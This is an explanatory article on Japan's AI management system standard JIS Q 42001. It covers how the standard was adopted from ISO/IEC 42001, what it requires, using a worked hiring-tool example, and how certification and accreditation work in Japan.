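# JIS Q 42001: Japan's national standard for AI management systems

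## What JIS Q 42001 is and how it became a Japanese standard

JIS Q 42001:2025 is Japan's national standard for AI management systems. It sets requirements for building and running an AI management system (AIMS), which consists of the policies, roles, processes and records an organization uses to direct and control its work with AI. The standard covers organizations that develop AI, provide it to others or only use it. The head of Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) established it on 20 August 2025. It adopts ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, without changing its technical content or structure.

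### Rules for an organization, not for a product

A management system standard sets requirements for how an organization works, while many other standards describe things such as the thread of a screw or the strength of a steel bar. It requires, for instance, that senior managers take responsibility for a subject, that staff assess the risks and keep records, and that someone checks the work and corrects any problems found. ISO 9001 does this for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. According to METI's *New International Standard for AI Management Systems Published* (2024), ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same approach and structure.

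The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), the public body that publishes guidance on evaluating AI safety, covered ways of showing that requirements are met in its *適合性評価サブワーキンググループ（適合性評価 SWG）2025 年度活動報告書* (2026). The report divides certification into three main types, for organizations, products and people. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is for organizations, so a company can satisfy the standard without any outsider having measured how accurate or safe a particular AI model is.

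Management system standards also share a structure. In his slides on AI regulation and standards, *AI規正論2.0*, the legal scholar Fumio Shimpo (2025) lists the common parts: the same ten clause numbers and titles, the same wording for basic requirements, and the same definitions of terms such as "organization", "top management" and "risk". A firm that already runs an information security management system can therefore extend it to AI instead of building a separate system.

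The preface to the Japanese text, in JSA's *情報技術－人工知能－マネジメントシステム* (2025), gives technical reasons for AI to have its own management standard in addition to the existing general standards for IT. Automated decisions can be opaque and hard to explain. Developers derive a system's behaviour from data rather than writing out its logic, which changes how they build it and how they show that it works. A system that keeps learning while in use can also drift from the behaviour its developers checked.

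The international text, ISO/IEC 42001, comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish standards that countries may adopt as their own. The two organizations work on information technology through a joint technical committee, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 has handled AI since 2017. SC 42 has five standing working groups, and the one responsible for terms, concepts and other foundations wrote the standard. METI, which is not a neutral source on this, credits Japanese experts with making important proposals and leading the discussion.

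A JIS, or Japanese Industrial Standard, is a standard that a Japanese minister establishes under the Industrial Standardization Act. Under the text of that law in Japanese Law Translation's *産業標準化法* (1949), nobody may call a document a JIS, or anything confusingly similar, unless a minister has established it by one of the routes in the Act. Despite the word "industrial", the permitted subjects include software, services and, in the fourteenth item of the list, the methods by which businesses manage themselves. JIS Q 42001 falls under that item. The letter Q marks management standards.

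### What identical adoption means

A country can adopt an international standard as a national standard in identical or modified form. An identical adoption (IDT) keeps the technical content and structure of the original. A modified adoption (MOD) departs from the original in some respect, so its requirements may differ.

According to its preface, JIS Q 42001 is an identical adoption of the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The preface also explains that a dotted underline marks notes the Japanese drafters added to the international text. These notes are for reference only and create no requirements.

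By contrast, JIS Q 38500:2015, a related standard on how an organization's leaders govern its IT, recasts a 2008 international text in the JIS format. *産業標準案作成対象テーマの審議について*, a list of proposed standards that includes JIS Q 42001, calls this an irregular modified adoption and proposes replacing it with an identical one. The list comes from the Japanese Standards Association (JSA), the private organization that publishes JIS Q 42001. JSA clearly considers identical adoption better.

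J-AISI describes JIS Q 42001 as a translation of ISO/IEC 42001, which is a fair description of its wording. The JIS also has official standing, which a translation alone would not. It went through a statutory procedure, a minister gave it the ministry's authority, and the law requires the state to review it within a fixed time.

The purpose of JIS Q 42001 was to give Japan a standard identical to the international text. In the proposal, JSA cites a European count of more than 600 guidelines and laws on AI and complains that organizations claiming to manage AI mean different things by it. A common text would let them build management systems that are consistent in Japan and abroad. But Japan could not add a requirement of its own, even one well suited to Japanese conditions, without making its standard differ from the international one.

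### From the international text to the official gazette

According to Shimpo, SC 42's draft went to an international vote in 2022 and the final draft went to another in 2023. ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December 2023. METI announced it in Japan four weeks later, when it was still only an international standard.

The Japanese version began with JSA's proposal, which set July 2024 as the planned start. JSA had to show that the subject was on the Act's list, that standardizing it would bring a recognized benefit and none of the recognized drawbacks, and that there was a case for a national standard. The proposal could cover the last point in a few words because turning an existing international standard into a JIS counts as sufficient grounds.

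The Information Processing Society of Japan (IPSJ), a learned society, then prepared the first draft. Its standards commission set up a drafting committee chaired by 髙村博紀 (Takamura). Shimpo reports that some of the members had worked as experts on the international text from its early stages. This helped them translate it faithfully, since they knew what the English clauses were meant to settle. It also meant that people who had worked on the original were preparing its national adoption, which makes the composition of the next committee more important.

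That next committee belonged to JSA. JSA has eleven such committees, including one for management system standards, but JIS Q 42001 went to the one for the information field. Its ten members appear by name in the front matter of JSA's published text, and their affiliations show which interests had a seat:

| Interest | Affiliations |
|---|---|
| Research and higher education | National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (chair), Asia University, Tokyo Denki University |
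| Makers and suppliers | Hitachi, NEC, the trade association for business machines and information systems |
| Business users and consumers | An association of companies that use information systems, an association of consumer advisers |
| Government and public agencies | Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Information-technology Promotion Agency |

Judging by the members' affiliations, suppliers hold three of the ten seats. Only the consumer advisers speak for the people AI systems make decisions about, such as job applicants or borrowers. No member comes from a company whose main business is building AI models.

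Before a minister can establish a JIS, the public can comment on it. JSA's *意見受付公告(JIS)*, the page that carries the notices, specifies a comment period of at least 60 days. The exact dates for JIS Q 42001 are uncertain. JSA's slides on committee procedure (2025) place the comment notice before the committee deliberates on a finished draft, and JSA's *産業標準案の作成及び審議について* (2025) shows that JSA submitted the JIS Q 42001 draft to the committee on 27 May 2025. If JSA kept to its usual order, the comment period opened no later than the end of March.

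After the committee approved the draft, JSA submitted it to the METI minister under Article 14(1) of the Act. The minister established the standard on 20 August 2025, and the official gazette published notice the same day. This was 12 weeks after the draft went to the committee, 13 months after the planned start of work, and 20 months after the international standard was published. The proposed title had "AI management system" after the words for artificial intelligence, which the final title shortened to "management system", as in the English.

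### The two routes, and whether JISC reviewed the standard

The Article 14 route has existed only since 1 July 2019, when an amendment promulgated in May 2018 took effect. Before that, every draft JIS had to pass through the Japanese Industrial Standards Committee (JISC), a council attached to METI with up to 30 regular members, whom the METI minister appoints on the recommendation of the ministers concerned. Private organizations with the necessary expertise can now be accredited as drafting bodies and send their drafts straight to the minister. The main differences between the two routes are as follows.

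| | Ordinary route | Accredited-body route |
|---|---|---|
| Articles of the Act | 11 to 13 | 14 |
| Who may submit a draft | Any interested party | An accredited drafting body |
| Who deliberates on the draft | JISC | The drafting body's own committee |
| What the minister must find | The draft reflects all substantial interests and does not discriminate unfairly | The same |
| Who re-examines the standard within five years | JISC | Normally the body that submitted it |

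The change was meant to speed up the making of standards. METI's one-page explanation, *JIS制定の民間主導による迅速化（認定産業標準作成機関のスキーム）*, cites the pace of the "fourth industrial revolution" and the knowledge that private bodies already have. On the ordinary route, the group that writes a draft deliberates on it, and then JISC does so again. The newer route removes this repetition by having the drafting body do JISC's part of the work.

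METI's *認定産業標準作成機関制度に関するガイドライン* (2026) therefore sets conditions on how such a body operates. The committee must combine neutral members, producers and consumers, and neither producers nor consumers may hold more than half the seats. Anyone with a substantial interest, Japanese or foreign, must have a way to take part and to object. The body may reject an objection only with its committee's approval, and it must explain the reasons to the objector and record them in its submission to the minister. Staff who draft standards may not also work in certification. Accreditation lapses after three years unless the ministers concerned renew it.

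The arrangement is weaker when a drafting body leaves the first draft to an outside working group, as JSA did with IPSJ, because METI does not require such a group to be neutral or transparent. Under JSA's rule, its drafting groups should in principle include the same three kinds of member, but the formal guarantee of balance lies with the committee that receives the draft. The risk of an unbalanced draft is modest for an identical adoption, because the drafters had little freedom over the substance, but it would matter more for a standard written from scratch.

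Accounts differ on whether JISC deliberated on JIS Q 42001 before it became a standard. J-AISI's report of April 2026 states that the gazette notice followed deliberation by JISC, while Shimpo writes that the minister used the system that allows a standard to go ahead without JISC. The legal text supports Shimpo's account. The foreword of the standard cites a submission from JSA under Article 14(1) of the Act, and Article 14(2) exempts such submissions from Article 11, which requires a JISC resolution. METI's diagram of the system, in *認定産業標準作成機関（認定機関）について*, also shows drafts from accredited bodies bypassing JISC.

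The Act removes a minister's duty to consult JISC but does not forbid asking for its opinion. Nothing suggests that the minister did so here. According to the cover of JSA's text, the accredited body both drafted the standard and deliberated on it, and the front matter lists JSA's information-field committee as the committee that deliberated. JISC did not review this standard, so J-AISI's sentence is wrong.

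This is odd, since JSA is a member of the J-AISI group that produced the report. The reason may be habit, because every JIS went through JISC for decades. JISC's name also still appears in the newer process, since accredited bodies must announce on its website that they have begun work on a draft.

Under the Act, standards from both routes are called JIS and have the same legal status. The routes differ in who weighs the competing interests. For JIS Q 42001, ten people on a private association's committee did this, and the minister then approved the standard.

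### The five-year review and the neighbouring standards

Every JIS is subject to review. Within five years of establishing a standard through Article 14, the minister must order the drafting body to examine whether it is still appropriate. For JIS Q 42001, the deadline for that order is 20 August 2030. After JSA reports, the minister confirms, revises or abolishes the standard.

Five years is an outer limit, and JSA can propose a revision sooner. JSA's slides list grounds that include changes in technology, new legislation and a revision of the international original, which is the most relevant ground for an identical adoption. The JIS does not change automatically when ISO and IEC revise their text. In February 2024, for example, ISO added a climate requirement to 31 management system standards, and JSA then had to plan a revision of a records management standard that Japan had adopted only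 the year before. If ISO and IEC published a new edition of ISO/IEC 42001, the Japanese text would no longer match the current international one until the minister established a revision.

Two companion standards are already in place. JIS X 22989:2023 supplies the vocabulary. It defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set (quoted in Sugimura, 2024, *ISO/IEC 42001に基づく新たな適合性評価への期待*). JIS Q 38507:2026 (JSA, 2026, *情報技術－IT ガバナンス－AI（人工知能）の利活用が組織のガバナンスに与える影響*) offers guidance to the boards and other governing bodies of organizations that use AI. It reached the minister by the same Article 14 route as JIS Q 42001.

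## What the standard requires of an organization

Besides the rules common to all management system standards, JIS Q 42001 has requirements that address the concerns in its preface: opaque decisions, behaviour learned from data, and systems that change in use. According to *What is an AIMS?*, published by ISMS-AC, the Japanese body that accredits certification bodies for AI management systems, the distinctive requirements are that an organization must assess how its AI systems affect people, take account of each system's life cycle, and define how it handles data. Under the English text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), organizations should concentrate on what is specific to AI.

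Suppose a Japanese food manufacturer with 900 employees buys a tool that screens job applications by scoring each one from 0 to 100. The firm receives about 2,000 applications a year. It plans to interview applicants who score 60 or more and email rejections to the rest. The firm and its figures are imaginary, but the use is typical. Shimpo lists recruitment support among the products and services that fall under the standard.

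### Who the standard covers

The standard applies to organizations of any size or type. Each one must work out its role in relation to its AI systems, because the role can affect which requirements and controls apply and how far. Tetsuya Gunji (2026), in *AIMS適合性評価制度の概要*, a set of slides by an ISMS-AC assessor, defines three roles:

- An AI producer designs, develops, tests and deploys products or services that use AI systems.
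- An AI provider supplies such products or services to others.
- An AI customer uses what a provider supplies.

The longer ISO/IEC list adds AI partners (such as data suppliers), AI subjects (such as people whose data a system processes), and authorities (such as regulators). One organization can hold several roles. Here the vendor is both producer and provider, the manufacturer is a customer, and the applicants are AI subjects. If the manufacturer retrained the tool on its own hiring records, it would also become a producer, and many more of the controls would be relevant to it.

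### Scope, leadership and policy (clauses 4 and 5)

The mandatory requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Under clause 4, an organization identifies the circumstances that affect its AI management system, such as laws, regulators' guidance, contracts and social norms. It must also decide whether climate change is relevant, a requirement that ISO later added to older management standards. The organization then identifies the interested parties and their requirements, and decides which requirements the system will address.

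The organization then sets the scope of the system, which can be narrow, and puts it in writing. NTT DATA, a large IT group, obtained certification as an AI provider in November 2025. Kyohei Fushida of NTT DATA (2026) explains in *ISO/IEC 42001 認証事例紹介* that the certification covers the development and provision of a single generative AI product. The food manufacturer might limit its scope to the personnel department's use of the screening tool and leave out the software that forecasts demand at its factories. When a firm is said to conform to the standard, it therefore helps to check the scope first.

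The scope also determines who has to lead. Clause 5 assigns the main duties to "top management". Where the scope covers only part of an organization, ISO/IEC defines top management as the people who direct that part. In the example this could be the head of personnel, so the board need not be involved.

Top management must supply resources, build the requirements into ordinary business processes and issue an AI policy. The policy must suit the organization's purpose, provide a framework for its objectives, and commit the organization to meeting applicable requirements and continually improving the management system. The manufacturer's policy might state that a named recruiter remains responsible for every rejection. The head of personnel then assigns someone to keep the management system in line with the standard and report on how well it works.

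### Risk assessment and impact assessment (clause 6)

Clause 6 contains most of what is specific to AI. An organization first sets its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then needs an assessment method that gives consistent and comparable results when different people repeat it. It uses this method to identify risks that affect its AI objectives, estimate their consequences and likelihood, compare the results with its criteria, and rank the risks for treatment.

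ISO/IEC defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad. Sugimura, a researcher who took part in the international work, reports having pressed for balanced attention to good and bad effects, because an AI product can also do far better than its makers expected.

The standard doesn't prescribe a risk scale, so the manufacturer defines its own. It rates likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two ratings. It accepts risks that score 8 or less and treats those that score higher.

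Before using the tool, the firm tries it on 400 old applications. Of the 320 people with no long career gap, 96 (30%) score at least 60. Of the 80 people who had spent more than a year out of work, for instance to raise a child, only 12 (15%) do. The difference could have a legitimate cause, such as a missing qualification, but the firm cannot tell from the scores alone. It records the risk that the tool gives people lower scores because of career gaps, which would lose the firm good candidates and lead to complaints. It rates the likelihood at 4 and the consequence at 3, for a risk score of 12.

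The AI system impact assessment is a separate, formal and documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing effects on individuals, groups and societies. The organization must consider the system's intended use, its foreseeable misuse, and the technical and social setting in which it operates. According to Sugimura, the subjects Annex B suggests for the part on individuals and groups include fairness, transparency, financial consequences, accessibility and human rights.

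A risk assessment starts from the organization's objectives and covers the organization's own losses as well as consequences for other people. An impact assessment leaves out the organization's losses. Because the two overlap considerably, a small firm may be tempted to do only the risk assessment, but it would then probably miss harms to other people that cause the firm no loss.

The manufacturer's impact assessment finds a harm of this kind. A mother who returns to work after three years may lose an interview without learning that software scored her application, and she has no way to ask for a review. If other employers in the region use the same tool, she may get the same result from each of them. These harms may not appear in the firm's accounts, but clause 6 requires the firm to consider the finding in its risk assessment. The firm therefore raises the consequence from 3 to 4, which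 increases the risk score from 12 to 16.

According to ISO/IEC, the requirements are not listed in order of importance or in the order an organization should carry them out. An organization can therefore do its impact assessment before finishing its risk assessment, even though the clause on impact comes later.

### JIS Q 42005, the guide to impact assessment

JIS Q 42001 requires an impact assessment but gives fairly little help with conducting it. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, published in May 2025, gives organizations more detailed guidance on how AI systems and their foreseeable uses may affect people and society.

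The METI minister established JIS Q 42005, Japan's version of the international standard on AI system impact assessment, on 20 August 2026, exactly a year after JIS Q 42001. Shimpo's 2025 slides had listed it as under consideration. According to JSA's *情報技術－人工知能（AI）－AI システム インパクトアセスメント* (2026), it is an identical adoption and was established under Article 14, as JIS Q 42001 was.

Half of the guide covers when to do an assessment, who is responsible, who approves the result, and how to set thresholds for sensitive or restricted uses. The other half covers what to write down, including the data, the model, the place of use, the people concerned, and the likely harms and benefits. One annex explains how to use the guide with JIS Q 42001, and another contains a sample template, which would save the manufacturer from designing its own form. The manufacturer could still conform to JIS Q 42001 without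 following the guide, as long as its own process met clause 6.

### Risk treatment and the statement of applicability

An organization must next decide what to do about each risk above its limit. It can, for example, avoid the risk by dropping that use of AI, or reduce it with controls. ISO/IEC defines a control as any measure that maintains or modifies risk, so policies and working habits count as controls, as does software.

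The manufacturer decides that a recruiter will read every application that scores below 60 and shows a career gap of more than a year. At the rates in the trial, this means about 340 applications a year. The manufacturer will also tell applicants about the tool and let anyone who fails request a human review. It expects these controls to reduce the likelihood from 4 to 2. The new risk score is 8, just within its limit, and an authorized manager approves the remaining risk.

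The organization then compares its controls with those in Annex A to check whether it has overlooked any. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. The statement must also include the identified risks and the controls that address them. An organization can add controls that are not in Annex A. The manufacturer, for example, adds a control that compares interview rates for people with and without career gaps every six months.

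### The four annexes and the 38 controls

The standard has four annexes. Annexes A and B are normative, meaning they are part of its binding text. Annexes C and D are informative and provide background.

- Annex A lists the reference controls.
- Annex B gives guidance on putting them into practice. For a data set, Sugimura notes, this includes recording its origin, the date of the last change, how people labelled it and any known or potential bias.
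- Annex C suggests objectives an organization might have for AI, such as fairness or robustness, and sources of risk, such as a high level of automation.
- Annex D discusses using the management system in different sectors, including health, finance and employment, and combining it with other management systems.

An organization must compare its own controls with the list in Annex A and give reasons for its choices. It does not have to adopt every control on the list, and it can adapt the guidance in Annex B to its own circumstances, even though both annexes are called "normative".

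Gunji counts nine control objectives and 38 controls. The table shows how the controls divide among the nine areas, with one example from each and the manufacturer's decision on it.

| Area of Annex A | Controls | One control | The manufacturer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies related to AI | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals | Include: review it every April |
| Internal organization | 2 | Provide a way to report concerns | Include: recruiters can report odd scores to someone outside their department |
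| Resources for AI systems | 5 | Document the data resources a system uses | Include: obtain a summary from the vendor |
| Assessing impacts | 4 | Assess effects on individuals and groups | Include: cover applicants with career gaps |
| AI system life cycle | 9 | Keep event logs, at least while the system is in use | Include: store each score and the reviewer's name |
| Data for AI systems | 5 | Set criteria for preparing data | Exclude: the firm does not train the model |
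| Information for interested parties | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents | Include: alert recruiters to faulty scores |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Keep to the system's intended use | Include: forbid its use for promotions |
| Third-party and customer relationships | 3 | Check that suppliers fit the organization's approach to responsible AI | Include: require notice of every model update |

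The standard lets organizations exclude controls because it applies to many kinds of organization. A model developer and a firm that buys a tool to screen applicants face different risks and control different parts of the system. If the buyer had to adopt the control on data preparation, it would write a procedure for work it never does, which would not make applicants any safer.

An organization may exclude a control because its risk assessment shows no need for it, or because no outside requirement calls for it. It must record the reason where an auditor can find it, which keeps it from skipping controls just to avoid work. The exclusion is justified only while that reason remains true. If the manufacturer started retraining the tool on its own records, it could no longer justify an exclusion on the grounds that it does not train the model.

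The rest of clause 6 covers objectives and planned changes. Objectives should be measurable where practicable, and the organization has to decide who will do what, by when, and how it will judge the results. The manufacturer aims to interview people with career gaps at no less than four-fifths of the rate for everyone else. The firm set this figure itself, as it did the risk scale.

### From plan to practice (clauses 7 to 10)

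Clause 7, on support, covers resources, competence, awareness, communication and documents. The manufacturer trains its recruiters to interpret the score and warns them that the difference between 59 and 61 means little. It keeps training records, the tool's manual and the current version number.

Clause 8 requires the organization to carry out its plans and check that the controls work, because a control may not have the intended effect, as ISO/IEC acknowledges in a note to the definition of "control". The organization must also repeat the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when there is a significant change, which is the standard's main way of dealing with systems that change in use.

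A firm that buys its AI depends heavily on its supplier to keep its assessments current. Suppose the manufacturer's supplier replaces the model in June. The manufacturer can run the new version on the same 400 applications and compare the results, but only if it knows about the change, which is why its contract has a clause on model updates. Without such a clause, the firm could follow its own procedures faithfully and still be relying on an assessment of a model it no longer uses.

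Clause 9 covers measurement, internal audit and management review. In this standard, "performance" refers to the results of both the AI systems and the management system. The manufacturer therefore tracks interview rates, which show the combined effect of the tool and the recruiters on applicants, and the share of required readings that recruiters complete.

An internal audit checks whether the management system meets the standard and the organization's own rules, and whether people follow it in practice. The organization does this itself or hires someone to do it on its behalf, unlike the external audits that lead to certification. The auditor must be impartial, so the manufacturer chooses someone from its accounts department. She checks 40 rejected applications with long career gaps for evidence that a recruiter read them, and finds none for six of them.

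Under clause 10, this is a nonconformity. The firm has to deal with the six cases, look for the cause and take steps to stop the problem from happening again. It reopens the applications and finds that recruiters, short of time in the busiest weeks of spring, sent rejections in batches. It changes the software so that no rejection goes out in such a case until a recruiter has recorded that they have read the application, and it plans to check the result after the next busy season. Senior managers see the audit findings and the interview rates at their regular review.

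The audit found a violation because the firm had made its own rule that recruiters should read these applications. Without that rule, the auditor would have had nothing to object to in the same 40 files.

### No threshold for accuracy, fairness or safety

According to METI's summary, the standard requires organizations to identify and reduce risks and to consider fairness and privacy, but it does not state how accurate, fair or safe an AI system has to be. A competitor of the manufacturer could buy the same tool, get the same trial results and set its limit at 16 instead of 8. It could then accept the risk and go on rejecting people by score alone, provided the law allowed this. An auditor might well ask how it arrived at 16, but could not cite a number in the standard to show that 16 was wrong, so both firms could conform.

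The standard is designed this way because one text has to serve a wide range of organizations and uses. In its introduction, ISO/IEC refers to the many uses of AI and the need to balance governance against innovation, and lets organizations match the level of control to each use. It also avoids specific guidance on management processes, leaving organizations to draw on other standards and their own experience. No single limit on error rates would make sense for a tool that ranks job applicants, one that reads X-rays and one that orders vegetables. Such limits fit better in laws, contracts or product standards, and checking whether a system meets them requires testing the system itself, using tests such as those in J-AISI's evaluation guides.

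This is a good reason for leaving out a universal number, but a weaker one for letting the organization alone decide how much risk other people should bear. Applicants are interested parties, so the manufacturer has to determine what they need and expect. But under clause 4, it decides which of those requirements its management system will address. If applicants want an explanation of their scores and no law entitles them to one, the manufacturer can note this and decline to provide it.

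The standard requires the competitor to record the risk, its score of 16 and the manager who accepted it. This record makes the decision easier to challenge later for anyone who can obtain it, but the standard does not require the competitor to publish it.

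## How certification to the standard works in Japan

An organization can show that it meets JIS Q 42001 by declaring that it does, having a customer audit it, or having an independent body audit it. Gunji reserves the word "certification" for the independent audit, which makes the common phrase "third-party certification" redundant. All three are forms of conformity assessment, the general term for showing whether someone or something meets stated requirements.

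The food manufacturer with the screening tool could use any of these methods. A self-declaration is cheapest, but outsiders would have to trust the firm's own claim. A customer's audit satisfies that customer, but a firm with 50 large customers might need 50 audits. A certificate costs money, but the firm can show it to everyone. Certification is voluntary because, as J-AISI notes, the standard is not compulsory in itself.

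### Who checks the certification bodies

The manufacturer pays the certification body that audits it, so customers may reasonably want someone to check the auditors. An accreditation body does this by assessing whether the certification body is competent and impartial. In Japanese, certification is *ninshō* and accreditation is *nintei*, which are easy to confuse. JSA's status as an accredited drafting body is also a *nintei*, but ministers grant it and it is unrelated to audits.

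ISMS-AC, a private association, is Japan's accreditation body for AI management systems. It assesses certification bodies and does not certify organizations itself, according to its *Overview of the AIMS conformity assessment scheme*. Its work began in 2002 at JIPDEC, a foundation that promotes the use of information technology. JIPDEC moved the work to a separate legal entity in 2018 to make it more independent, though the two still share staff.

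ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general rules for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds rules for bodies that certify AI management systems.

| Link in the chain | Assessor | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation body (ISMS-AC) | Accreditation bodies from other countries | ISO/IEC 17011 |
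| Certification bodies | ISMS-AC | ISO/IEC 17021-1 with ISO/IEC 42006 |
| Organizations that develop, provide or use AI | Certification bodies | ISO/IEC 42001 (in Japanese, JIS Q 42001) |

ISMS-AC's accreditation criteria of July 2025 are only a few pages long because they apply ISO/IEC 42006 unchanged. They also provide for an identical Japanese standard to replace it once one exists. The METI minister established that standard, JIS Q 42006, on 20 August 2026, by the same route as JIS Q 42001. According to JSA's *AIマネジメントシステムの審査及び認証を提供する機関に対する要求事項* (2026), JIS Q 42006 is an identical adoption of ISO/IEC 42006, so the switch added no requirements for certification bodies.

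An audit against ISO/IEC 42001 is also an audit against JIS Q 42001. Japanese companies have tended to name the international standard when they announce their certification, probably because foreign customers are more likely to know it.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for AI audits

NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from an Indian accreditation body, reproduces the requirements for certification bodies clause by clause. Under ISO/IEC 42006, each auditor must have:

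- education or professional training at university level
- at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- experience of at least ten audit days or three management system audits in the past five years.

One year of work with AI is not much for someone who may have to audit a company that trains its own models. The standard partly compensates by setting requirements for the whole team. Together, the auditors must know the client's type of AI, all the controls in Annex A, and subjects such as impact assessment, data quality and bias. They must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to the relevant part of the management system. For example, if parents returning to work hardly ever got interviews at the manufacturer, the team should be able to trace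 this to the recruiters' missed readings.

A team leader needs experience supervised by someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. For up to two years after the year of publication, experience of information security audits can count instead, presumably because such supervisors were scarce in 2025.

There are also rules for audit time, because clients have an interest in short audits. A binding annex sets out how to calculate the time, and another annex gives worked examples. The certification body can divide the hours among its auditors but cannot reduce the total. It must add time if it needs to evaluate how a client has corrected a nonconformity.

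Certification bodies must not advise their clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They also must not do a client's internal audits, even if the work is called something else. An auditor could tell the manufacturer that its training records have gaps, but could not recommend a particular product for keeping them.

The certification body must ask in advance whether the client will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. If it cannot do a proper audit without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the two sides agree on access. The certification body judges how much it needs to see, but this does not give it a general right to inspect code.

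Certificates for any management system list the holder, the sites, the scope and the expiry date. A certificate for an AI management system must also identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that it does not authorize the labelling of products, processes or services. Customers can use the version number to request the right statement, but they have to ask the certified firm for it because the certification body must keep most client information confidential.

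### From application to renewal

When the manufacturer applies, it tells the certification body the scope of certification it wants, its sites, any relevant processes it outsources, and the names of any consultants who helped it build the system. The names help to prevent conflicts of interest, because someone who advised the manufacturer should normally wait at least two years before taking part in its audit.

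The certification body then decides whether it has the right people and either accepts the application or explains why not. It must also check that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The manufacturer could leave its factories' forecasting software out of the scope, but it would have trouble excluding the recruiters who act on the scores. The vendor's own development work can stay outside the scope, provided the manufacturer's risk assessment covers its dependence on the vendor.

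The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the documents and judge whether the firm is ready. They also check how the system handles local regulation, which helps them choose what evidence to review later. In stage 2, they examine what people actually do, for instance by interviewing recruiters and sampling rejected applications, as the manufacturer's internal auditor did.

According to NABCB's checklist, the audit has to determine whether the management system is effective, whether the firm has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for, and whether it has met its objectives. The auditors would therefore compare the interview rate for people with career gaps against the firm's own target. A certification audit is not a legal compliance audit, according to a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1, so the auditors would not decide whether the firm complies with employment law.

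After the audit, the certification body reviews the report and decides on certification. It must make this decision itself. The reviewers need much the same knowledge of AI as the auditors, but the person who makes the final decision can know less if someone else has done the review.

A decision to certify starts a three-year cycle. If the manufacturer obtained its certificate on 1 October 2027, the first surveillance audit would have to take place within 12 months. Another would follow in 2029, and a renewal audit would be due in 2030, before the certificate expired.

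Between visits, the firm must promptly report changes that could affect its ability to meet the standard, such as a new owner or a major change to its processes. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 do not include a supplier's new model. The manufacturer might reasonably decide to handle a routine update under its own procedures, and nearly a year could then pass before an auditor saw how it had done so.

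### The Japanese scheme so far

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006 on 7 July 2025, and ISMS-AC opened accreditation the next day. It accredited the first two certification bodies, SGS Japan and TÜV Rheinland Japan, on 14 January 2026, as JIPDEC's *ISMS-ACが国内の認証機関に対して初のAIMS認定！* (2026) announced. J-AISI still counted only two accredited bodies in late April, and a chronology that ISMS-AC (2026) presented in June lists no later accreditation. Another certification body, the Japan Quality Assurance Organization, has offered ISO/IEC 42001 audits since January 2026, but J-AISI does not list it as accredited for AI.

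J-AISI reports that the two accredited bodies have certified several organizations in Japan, but it doesn't give a total. Information security certification is far more common. According to Gunji, 27 certification bodies had certified 8,435 organizations under ISMS-AC's accreditation as of March 2026.

The information security certification scheme also started small. ISMS-AC counted 144 certified organizations at the end of the scheme's first fiscal year, and the total did not pass 1,000 until the fourth. ISMS-AC says these certificates are now widely used as evidence in business deals and government procurement, which gives suppliers a strong reason to get one. AI certification is likely to grow the same way only if buyers start asking for it.

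The United States, South Korea, India, the Netherlands and Singapore had accreditation for AI management systems earlier than Japan, before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. According to Gunji's slides, the American accreditation body ANAB had accredited 11 certification bodies by March 2026, and South Korea's KAB had accredited six.

### Certificates that predate Japanese accreditation

Some Japanese companies were certified before ISMS-AC opened its scheme. i-PRO, a security camera maker that used to belong to Panasonic, obtained a certificate from the British Standards Institution (BSI) on 10 May 2025, two months earlier. In its announcement on the trade site SecurityInformed, the company calls this the first certification in Japan. That is doubtful unless it means the first by BSI's Japanese arm, because Gunji also lists a certificate from SGS Japan for a company called Godot and links to an announcement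 that appears to date from April 2025.

i-PRO's certificate may have had foreign accreditation behind it. BSI (2024) announced in December 2024 that the Dutch accreditation body, RvA, had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001. But i-PRO's announcement names no accreditation body, so this remains a plausible guess. It also describes the certificate only as covering the company's "AI management systems", which does not tell a customer which cameras or departments the auditors looked at.

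NTT DATA's certificate has a much clearer scope. It covers only one product, LITRON Generative Assistant, according to TÜV Rheinland (2025), which announced the certificate on 4 December 2025. NTT DATA Group Corporation and NTT DATA Japan hold the certificate, and NTT DATA plans to widen its scope.

This was TÜV Rheinland Japan's first certificate to the standard. The announcement came about six weeks before ISMS-AC accredited the company, so the original certificate cannot have been issued under that accreditation. TÜV Rheinland names no other accreditation body in the announcement.

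Without accreditation, no outside body has confirmed that the auditors were competent to certify AI management systems. The audit itself may still have been good. TÜV Rheinland Japan may well have worked in much the same way in November as it did in January, when ISMS-AC accredited it.

### Recognition abroad

Accreditation bodies sign mutual recognition agreements so that certificates issued in one country are recognized in others. Signatories regularly assess one another against ISO/IEC 17011. If they find each other's work sound, they treat certificates from the certification bodies they accredit as equivalent. ISMS-AC signed such agreements for information security in 2018, so a Japanese firm's information security certificate is recognized abroad.

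AI management systems do not yet have the same arrangement. In July 2024, members of the Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC) agreed at a meeting in the United Arab Emirates to add these systems to their agreement once ISO/IEC 42006 was published, which happened a year later. In April 2026, however, J-AISI still described the AI part of the agreement as yet to come, and in June ISMS-AC was preparing to sign it. At the global level, a technical committee meeting in Bangkok in October 2025 left the question for a new organization, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, to study further.

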